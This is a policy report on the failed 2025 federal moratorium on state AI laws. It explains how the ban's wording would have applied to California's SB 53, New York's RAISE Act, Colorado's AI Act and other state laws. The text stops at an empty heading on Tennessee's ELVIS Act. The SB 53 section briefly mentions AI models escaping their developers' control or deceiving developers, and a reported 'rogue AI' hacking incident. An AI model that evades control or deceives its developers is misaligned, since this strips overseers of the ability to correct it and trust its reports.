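# The State AI Laws That the 2025 Guthrie Moratorium Would Have Blocked, and How AI Safety Groups Judged It

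## What the moratorium said and how it sorted state laws

The Guthrie moratorium was a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It was Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill titled the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first text on 11 May 2025, according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). The House kept the ban, but the Senate removed it, so it never took effect.

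The section of the bill that contained the moratorium also gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Guthrie said the moratorium would protect "the integrity of this project" from state laws that could endanger American technological leadership, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Pairing the moratorium with this spending also had a procedural use. Republicans were moving the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions that have little to do with the budget. In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, Zweifel-Keegan thought the committee was preparing to answer such an objection by arguing that a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of commercial AI and so gets in the way of federal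 purchases. He expected critics to find this argument contrived.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued more broadly at the committee's hearing that regulating AI was Congress's job and that Congress should do it without delay. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he said.

The ban then went through three votes:

- On 14 May the committee approved it 29–24, after an amendment to remove it failed.
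- On 22 May the House passed the whole bill 215–214, with the ban in it, as IAPP reported.
- On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a revised version. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, name Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the one vote against removal. A late compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, which would have cut the period to five years, had collapsed the night before.

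The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban, attributes the moratorium's failure to bad drafting and procedural trouble. The rest of the bill became law on 4 July 2025. If the moratorium had stayed in the bill, it would have run until July 2035.

### A ban with no federal rule behind it

In preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this in several ways. It can set a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to be stricter; the Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model. It can set a single national standard and forbid states to depart from it. Or it can forbid state rules without replacing them, as the moratorium would have done.

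Zweifel-Keegan uses "preemption" more narrowly, since for him it requires Congress to commit to a policy of its own. He sees a moratorium as a fallback for when Congress can't, and one that may be easier to defend in court. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, is less confident about how a moratorium would fare in court. He sees tension with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. He also notes that the section put no federal agency in charge of writing replacement rules, whereas aviation has the Federal Aviation Administration and clean air has the Environmental Protection Agency.

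A national standard would replace the many sets of state duties on a firm selling hiring software with one federal set, while the moratorium would have left the firm with no AI-specific duties beyond those federal law already imposed.

Supporters answered that plenty of older law would remain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where the idea of a "learning period" moratorium began in 2024, listed civil rights law, product defect law, rules against deceptive practices and court-made common law. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from putting new taxes on internet access, as a precedent. That law dealt with a single well-defined activity, which "regulating AI" is not. How much older law would have survived depended on the wording of the ban and its exceptions.

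### What changed between the committee and the House floor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), the draft of 11 May, barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House-passed text differed in four ways that matter here:

- The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" those systems, which is at least as wide and probably wider.
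- It applied only to systems "entered into interstate commerce". Most commercial AI products cross state lines, so this mainly helped laws about a state's own in-house use.
- States could go on enforcing any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty.
- The definition of an AI system lost the words "software" and "application". This probably changed little, since the definition still covered any "tool" and AI models were software by definition.

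A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups. The committee wanted to preserve both enforcement against child sexual abuse material and criminal penalties for AI abuses generally.

The reach of the ban came from its definitions. For AI itself the drafters borrowed a 2020 federal definition: roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. They then named three things that states could not regulate:

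- An *AI model* is a software component that implements AI and turns a defined set of inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques.
- An *AI system* is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI.
- An *automated decision system* is a computational process whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, materially influences or replaces a human decision. The process can come from machine learning or AI, but also from statistical modeling or data analytics.

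The definition of automated decision systems is the one that covers older technology, such as an ordinary regression that produces a credit score. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block the law's rules on consumer profiling, even though they never mention artificial intelligence.

### The test in steps

The moratorium applied to enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed this out but doubted that many would bother. Whether the House text would have blocked a given law depends on four questions.

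1. Does the law limit, restrict or otherwise regulate a covered model or system in interstate commerce? If it doesn't, the ban never reaches it.
2. Does it impose a substantive requirement on AI? The bill lists design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees, and then adds "or other requirement", so nearly any duty counts. A law that only clears obstacles to AI or speeds up permits is safe.
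3. If there is a requirement, does it come from federal law or from a generally applicable law, meaning one that treats AI in the same way as other technology doing a comparable job? If so, the state can keep enforcing it. Any fee must also be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable technology.
4. Does breaking the provision carry a criminal penalty? If so, that provision survives whatever the earlier answers were. The rest of the statute does not survive with it, so a deepfake law could keep its criminal offense and lose its right to sue.

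The moratorium might not have blocked private lawsuits, because the bill barred states from enforcing the laws but didn't mention victims who sue. Cantwell nevertheless counted private rights of action among the things it would block, and the mention of civil liability in the list of requirements supports her reading.

### The trouble with "and"

Question 3 would spare more state laws than the bill's literal text. Read literally, the first exception protects a law only if it meets three conditions: it (i) has the primary purpose and effect of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining its adoption, (ii) imposes no substantive requirement on AI except under federal or generally applicable law, and (iii) imposes no fee except a fair one. A state's general ban on deceptive advertising, for example, applies equally to chatbots and brochures, but its purpose is not to promote AI, so it fails condition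 (i). Whether it survived would then depend on question 1, and on whether a court thought a general advertising law was "regulating" AI.

Hardly anyone who wrote about the ban read it that way. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats laws that help AI adoption and generally applicable laws as separate exceptions. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech joined the exceptions with "or" in its summary of the committee draft. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that a general consumer protection law could still apply to AI. Obernolte told a House hearing that states would be free to use such laws if they did not target AI specifically.

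Putting "or" between all three clauses also fails, because any law that charges no fee would then be exempt under clause (iii) alone, and the moratorium would have blocked almost nothing. The workable reading exempts a law that meets clause (i) or (ii) and also satisfies the fee rule in clause (iii). Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, describe the Senate's late-June version this way in *The AI Moratorium*. They thought its drafters had rearranged the paragraphs to make clear that the fee rule qualified both of the other exceptions.

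The drafting history gives some support to the literal reading. In the committee draft, removing obstacles and streamlining procedures were two separate conditions, joined to the rest by "and". Before the House vote, the drafters merged them with "or" but left the later "and" in place. A company fighting a state law could have argued that they did so deliberately. The state's best reply would have been that the literal reading makes the words about generally applicable laws almost useless, because very few such laws exist mainly to promote AI. Courts try to avoid readings that leave parts of a statute without effect. The state would probably have won, but only after years of litigation.

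Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, called the committee draft "very well written" and read it as stopping enforcement of anything that involved AI or automated decisions. He thought a state could still get around it by charging the same conduct as an unfair and deceptive practice and leaving the words "automated decision making" out of the complaint. That works only if the general law survives, which depends on the same "and".

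### Two laws put through the test

Illinois HB 3773, enacted in August 2024, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI in employment decisions where the result is discrimination against protected groups, or where the AI uses zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. Software that ranks applicants is an automated decision system, and most of it is sold across state lines, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The law both requires notice and limits use. Neither rule applies to a manager with a paper checklist, so the law is not generally applicable. ARI describes no criminal penalty in the law. ARI rated the law likely void, which looks right for the notice rule. For discrimination, Illinois could fall back on the Human Rights Act's older ban, which forbids employers to discriminate by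 any means and so has a good claim to be generally applicable.

California SB 896, enacted in September 2024, sets rules for generative AI within state agencies and requires yearly analyses of the technology's threats to critical infrastructure. Haykel stopped at question 1 because the law does not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce, so the ban was unlikely to void it.

That verdict is less certain because Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, agreed that states could govern AI they build but thought the ban would stop them from enforcing rules on commercial AI they buy. ARI rated New Hampshire's HB 1688, which restricts how state agencies use AI, as unlikely to be blocked, while Cantwell listed it as preempted. ARI's own reasoning gives her some support, since ARI rated a Maine law on government facial surveillance "possibly"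 void partly because that law forbids agreements with outside suppliers. California's threat analyses look safe on either view, but any rule in SB 896 about which commercial products an agency may use looks less safe.

### ARI's tally

Haykel published the white paper on 6 June 2025. It covered 16 enacted state laws in five policy areas: consumer protection, government use, children's online safety, transparency and accountability, and harms from generative AI. Haykel compared each law with the wording that the House and Senate versions shared, and rated the chance that the ban would void it.

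| ARI's rating | Laws | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely void (6) | Illinois HB 3773 (employment) and HB 2557 (video interviews); Utah SB 149 (AI disclosure); Colorado SB 24-205 (high-risk AI); California SB 942 (labels on AI content) and AB 2013 (training data) | The law places duties or limits on AI as such |
| Possibly void (8) | Texas HB 4 (privacy); Maine LD 1585 (facial surveillance); New York SB 7694A, Connecticut SB 3 and Utah SB 194 (children online); Wisconsin AB 664 (political ads); Virginia HB 2124 (synthetic content); Tennessee SB 2096 (voice and likeness) | The law arguably reaches beyond AI, or regulates AI's outputs and not AI itself |
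| Unlikely (2) | California SB 896 and New Hampshire HB 1688 (state agencies) | No clear link to interstate commerce |

These are one analyst's judgments, and ARI opposed the ban. Haykel accepted that federal preemption could spare small firms the cost of complying with many different state rules, but objected that this version would leave a "regulatory vacuum". Opponents have a reason to read a ban broadly, and the paper adopts a self-described expansive interpretation. Haykel also acknowledged doubts, placing half of the sample in the middle category and conceding that the children's online safety laws did not seem to be an intended target. The "likely" ratings are the best supported, since each of those six laws names AI and imposes rules about it.

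Haykel chose the laws as case studies, so six out of 16 is not an estimate of the share of all state AI laws that the moratorium would have blocked. For a total, Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cited Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the ban, which counted at least 200 laws, including rules for self-driving vehicles.

### The first Senate version

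On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own text, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces in full. It tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. The text added $500 million to the program and barred states that enforced AI laws from receiving any further money from it. Tying the ban to spending gave it a better chance of surviving the Byrd rule.

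The Senate drafters also changed the exceptions, though they kept the troublesome "and". They removed the exception for criminal penalties, so a state's criminal deepfake law would have escaped the ban only if it qualified as generally applicable. But they no longer required a general law to treat AI the same way as comparable technology, and they gave "a body of common law" as an example of a generally applicable law.

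On paper, a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Hung doubts that this was much of a choice, given that all 50 states receive the funding. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo on the late-June text, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion in the program, not just the new $500 million. They also noted that the central sentence was still a flat prohibition, as it had been in the 5 June version: no state "may enforce" such laws. Courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company could probably have sued to block a state law without waiting for the Department of Commerce to withhold any money.

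## New York's RAISE Act and California's bills after the SB 1047 veto

When the moratorium appeared in May 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force. Such laws require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for, disclose or report catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 became the first in the nation that September, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. Both were still bills in May, so for catastrophic risk the moratorium mainly threatened future laws. Haykel named RAISE and California's vetoed SB 1047 as the kind of frontier legislation that both the House and Senate texts would curb.

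### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, passed the California legislature in August 2024 by 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, wherever the developer had its headquarters. A July 2025 bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what developers would have had to do:

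- write and follow a safety and security protocol before training began
- build in the ability to shut the model down
- assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audit
- refrain from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

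Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and so could give false comfort about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025.

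SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which models it covers. Instead of prohibiting some releases, as SB 1047 would have, it requires developers to publish how they decide whether to release a model.

### How SB 53 grew

In May 2025 SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill. It barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed dangers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It did not require safety frameworks or incident reports, so the moratorium had no such requirements to block.

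Wiener announced the expansion on 9 July, eight days after the US Senate struck the moratorium, but the press release, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations, published only weeks before. Wiener ended one social media post about the new version with "No liability". Developers would have to publish their plans and test results, but the bill would not make them liable for releasing a model that caused critical harm.

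Lawmakers then cut the bill back. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns and lists the changes, including these:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
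- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let developers send risk assessments of internally used models to the state in confidence, where the earlier text had required publication.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

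They also added a moratorium that stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The state Senate approved the final text 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

### What SB 53 requires

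The law applies to a *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, meaning a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

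A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from models it uses internally. The state doesn't prescribe how a developer must handle any of these. But the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance, so the state can enforce what would otherwise be voluntary promises. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, which for large developers must include a summary of the risk assessments.

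**Incident reports.** A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the disclosure rules, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

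The $1 million maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large developer. The law therefore depends more on publicity than on fines. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that the research organization GovAI republished (2026), describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and government bodies checking their claims.

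SB 53's definition of an incident has already excluded one important case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called the gap a mistake. Late amendments probably contributed to the gap. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report any loss of control that caused injury or financial damage, but the final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's other reporting criteria require harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

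### RAISE before and after the governor's changes

RAISE passed the New York Senate on 12 June 2025, three weeks after the House had approved the moratorium and while the US Senate was still working on its own version. Its state senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared unregulated AI to a car with no seatbelts or airbags. Cantwell had doubted that many states would bother to pass AI laws they couldn't enforce, but New York's legislators acted before they knew whether the moratorium would become law.

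The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to the law California eventually passed. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The strongest provision barred them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or autonomous crime. Developers also had to report incidents such as the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

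Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed changes, which New York calls chapter amendments, on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

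The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeal the December text and replace it with one built on SB 53, with nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The new text drops the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and lowers the maximum penalties by 90%.

New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules and require further reports. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only their approach. But RAISE has no whistleblower section.

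| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model derived from one for over $5 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue over $500 million |
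| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | No | Yes | No |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 (90 days after signing), until the amendments replaced it on 27 March | 1 January 2027 |

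RAISE's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has the same deadline but doesn't face those fines for missing it.

The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the law as another unique state standard, a complaint that supporters of preemption make about state AI laws in general. The extra burden looks modest, because a company that reports to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California well before its 15-day deadline. New York could later use its rulemaking power to widen the gap between the two states' requirements. Illinois is a third state with a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

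### RAISE under the moratorium

Both versions of RAISE fail the moratorium's test, and neither is a close call.

1. *Does it regulate covered AI in interstate commerce?* Yes. The June text even defines an AI model in nearly the same words as the moratorium. New York's one opening would have been a model that a developer keeps for internal use, since such a model has arguably not "entered into interstate commerce". That might have saved the reports on internal use, but little else.
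2. *Does it impose a substantive requirement?* Yes. The safety protocols are documentation requirements, and the June text's ban on risky deployment is a limit on the models themselves.
3. *Does the requirement come from federal or generally applicable law?* No. RAISE applies only to frontier AI and has no counterpart for other technology. The amended version lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but the duty to report would still come from New York. The charge that funds the new office also falls only on AI developers, so it would probably fail the moratorium's separate rule on fees.
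4. *Does breaking it carry a criminal penalty?* No, the penalties are civil.

Private lawsuits, which the moratorium arguably left alone, could not have been used to enforce the RAISE Act either, because both versions of the act state that they create no private right to sue. The moratorium would have blocked most of SB 53 for the same reasons. Its requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports apply only to frontier AI.

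The moratorium would have removed states' power to hold companies to their safety frameworks and to require prompt reports when something goes wrong. It would not have ended the companies' own safety planning. According to the findings in the amended RAISE Act, the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them give consistent or sufficient information.

### The harder case of SB 53's whistleblowers

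SB 53's whistleblower protection is harder to classify because it regulates employers more than models. A company could obey it fully without changing how it trains, tests or sells its AI. California could therefore have argued at question 1 that the rule does not regulate AI models, and at question 2 that a ban on punishing employees is not a requirement imposed on AI. The legislature also put these rules in the Labor Code, apart from the frontier-model chapter, which would have helped California by making it easier for a court to judge them separately.

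A developer would have replied that the protection isn't generally applicable law, because it covers only staff at frontier developers and applies to risks from frontier models. The words "otherwise regulating" are broad enough to support this argument. The committee's summary of the section mentions no criminal penalty that would exempt it under question 4.

California probably had the better argument, since the moratorium's list of requirements mostly covers how AI is built, documented and taxed. The point is far from certain, and it would have mattered most in May 2025, when the bill was mainly about whistleblower protection.

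Even if the state had lost, AI workers would have kept some protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law, protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and it is about as generally applicable as a law can be. But it might not protect an engineer who reports a grave danger that breaks no law. SB 53 was meant to fill that gap, though the final version covers fewer people than Wiener first proposed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes that narrowed the bill.

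### Two laws California had already passed

Newsom signed two other AI bills in the days before he vetoed SB 1047, so unlike the frontier bills, they were already law when Guthrie released the moratorium. Neither deals with catastrophic risk.

AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data, including its sources, type, copyright and licensing status, and whether any of it is synthetic. The deadline was 1 January 2026, and the requirement applies to systems released since the start of 2022, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

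SB 942, signed on 19 September 2024, requires certain providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio both visibly and with embedded data, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting such content. Violations carry civil penalties.

Haykel rated both laws likely void, and it's hard to see a good argument against that rating for AB 2013. The moratorium's list of forbidden requirements includes both documentation and data handling, and the law applies only to generative AI. California would have had a slightly better argument for SB 942. Haykel gave Wisconsin's rule on AI in political ads only a "possible" rating, because a court might treat it as regulating what AI produces and not the AI itself. California could have made the same argument about SB 942's labels, but it would have been weaker than Wisconsin's, because SB 942 places its duties on the companies that provide AI systems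 and requires them to design those systems to embed the marks.

### SB 813 and voluntary audits

Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law, state Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the date as 9 September 2026.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). The enacted law is much milder. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognizing "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If they do, they may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from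 an AI system, a court may consider that the system passed an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

SB 813 brings back the outside audits that lawmakers cut from SB 53, but makes them voluntary. McNerney presented it as California stepping in because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Yet the moratorium probably would not have blocked this law, because the law puts duties on a state agency and on auditors who choose to apply, not on AI models or their developers.

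### Enforcement and legal challenges

New York can't enforce RAISE until 1 January 2027. California has been able to enforce SB 53 since the start of 2026, but the public has had little official information about how the law is working. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized summary of them isn't due until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's recommendations on whether to change the law's thresholds are due the same day.

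On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department announced a task force to do this on 9 January 2026. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order. Lawyers have suggested that challengers could attack RAISE as compelled speech or as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Challengers could also argue that federal AI policy displaces it, but an executive order is a much weaker basis for that argument than the moratorium, an act of Congress, would have been.

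## Colorado's AI Act, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and the deepfake and chatbot laws

Unlike the frontier bills, the state AI laws that existed in May 2025 mostly dealt with how people and companies use AI, for example to screen job applicants, imitate a singer or talk to customers. The moratorium would have blocked almost all of Colorado's AI Act and left at least one deepfake law only partly enforceable. Whether it blocked several others would have depended on how courts interpreted a few words.

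### Colorado's first AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The act required developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems on people) to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects caused by an automated decision system. Deployers also had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact. For example, an employer that ranked applicants with AI would have had to study whether the software might disadvantage older people and manage that risk.

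Haykel rated Colorado's AI Act likely void because it made developers of high-risk systems civilly liable. The moratorium's list of forbidden requirements includes civil liability and documentation, which would cover the act's impact assessments. The act's duties applied only to AI, so they were not generally applicable, and its penalties were civil. Colorado's ordinary antidiscrimination laws would have been much more likely to survive.

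Polis had reservations when he signed the act and later supported the moratorium, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that favors state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

### xAI's lawsuit

Colorado never enforced SB 24-205, even without the moratorium. According to the compliance firm GLACIS (2026), legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and instead postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, in a bill that Polis signed on 28 August 2025.

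In April 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act. HR Dive reported that xAI relied on the First Amendment, the commerce clause, due process and equal protection. On free speech, xAI argued that the discrimination rules would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

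The federal government moved to join the case two weeks later, in its first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

The parties then agreed to pause the case. On 27 April, the federal magistrate judge's *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred the attorney general from enforcing SB 24-205 or any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The bar covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, so the attorney general can't punish those violations even after the ruling.

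Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the order covers it too. Companies that break the new law in its first weeks will probably never face state penalties.

### What Colorado's new law drops and keeps

SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It regulates technology that processes personal data and produces an output that "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. These are the main duties that remain:

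- Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, what categories of data they trained it on (where known), what its limits are and how a human should review its output.
- Deployers must give notice that they use the technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
- After a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it.
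- That person can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human with the authority to overturn the decision to review it, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score because it has her income wrong. Under the new law, she can correct the income and ask a trained employee to reconsider, but she has no right to correct the score. SB 24-205 would also have required the bank to assess in advance whether the software discriminated. The new law instead relies on Colorado's existing antidiscrimination laws to address discrimination, and it splits liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

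Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. EPIC objects that the law also exempts many of the industries most likely to use these systems. Health providers, for instance, are largely exempt.

The moratorium would also have blocked the lighter law, SB 26-189. The law relies on nearly the same idea of material influence as the moratorium's definition of automated decision systems, and it lists ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways to influence a decision. Its notice and documentation requirements apply when a lender uses such a system, but not when a loan officer works from a paper file. The moratorium had no exception for requirements that are cheap to meet.

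### Where Colorado's rules and the lawsuit stand

The definition of material influence will determine how many companies the new law covers. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, the Colorado Department of Law asked for views on two standards. The first would count any output that has more than a trivial effect on a decision, while the second would count only an output that is a substantial factor in it. If a hiring manager looks at an applicant's score but decides mainly on a long interview, the score might meet the first standard but not the second.

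The department revised its draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses should have at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind it later. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

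The attorney general must adopt some of these rules before 1 January 2027. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date for the law's start in *A view from DC*. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day but cover only tools that decide without meaningful human involvement.

xAI's deadline depends on Colorado's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, but Chung's order gives the company 28 days from the final adoption of the rules. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, since it removed many of the provisions xAI attacked. The repealed act still matters in Washington, though. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned it.

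### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

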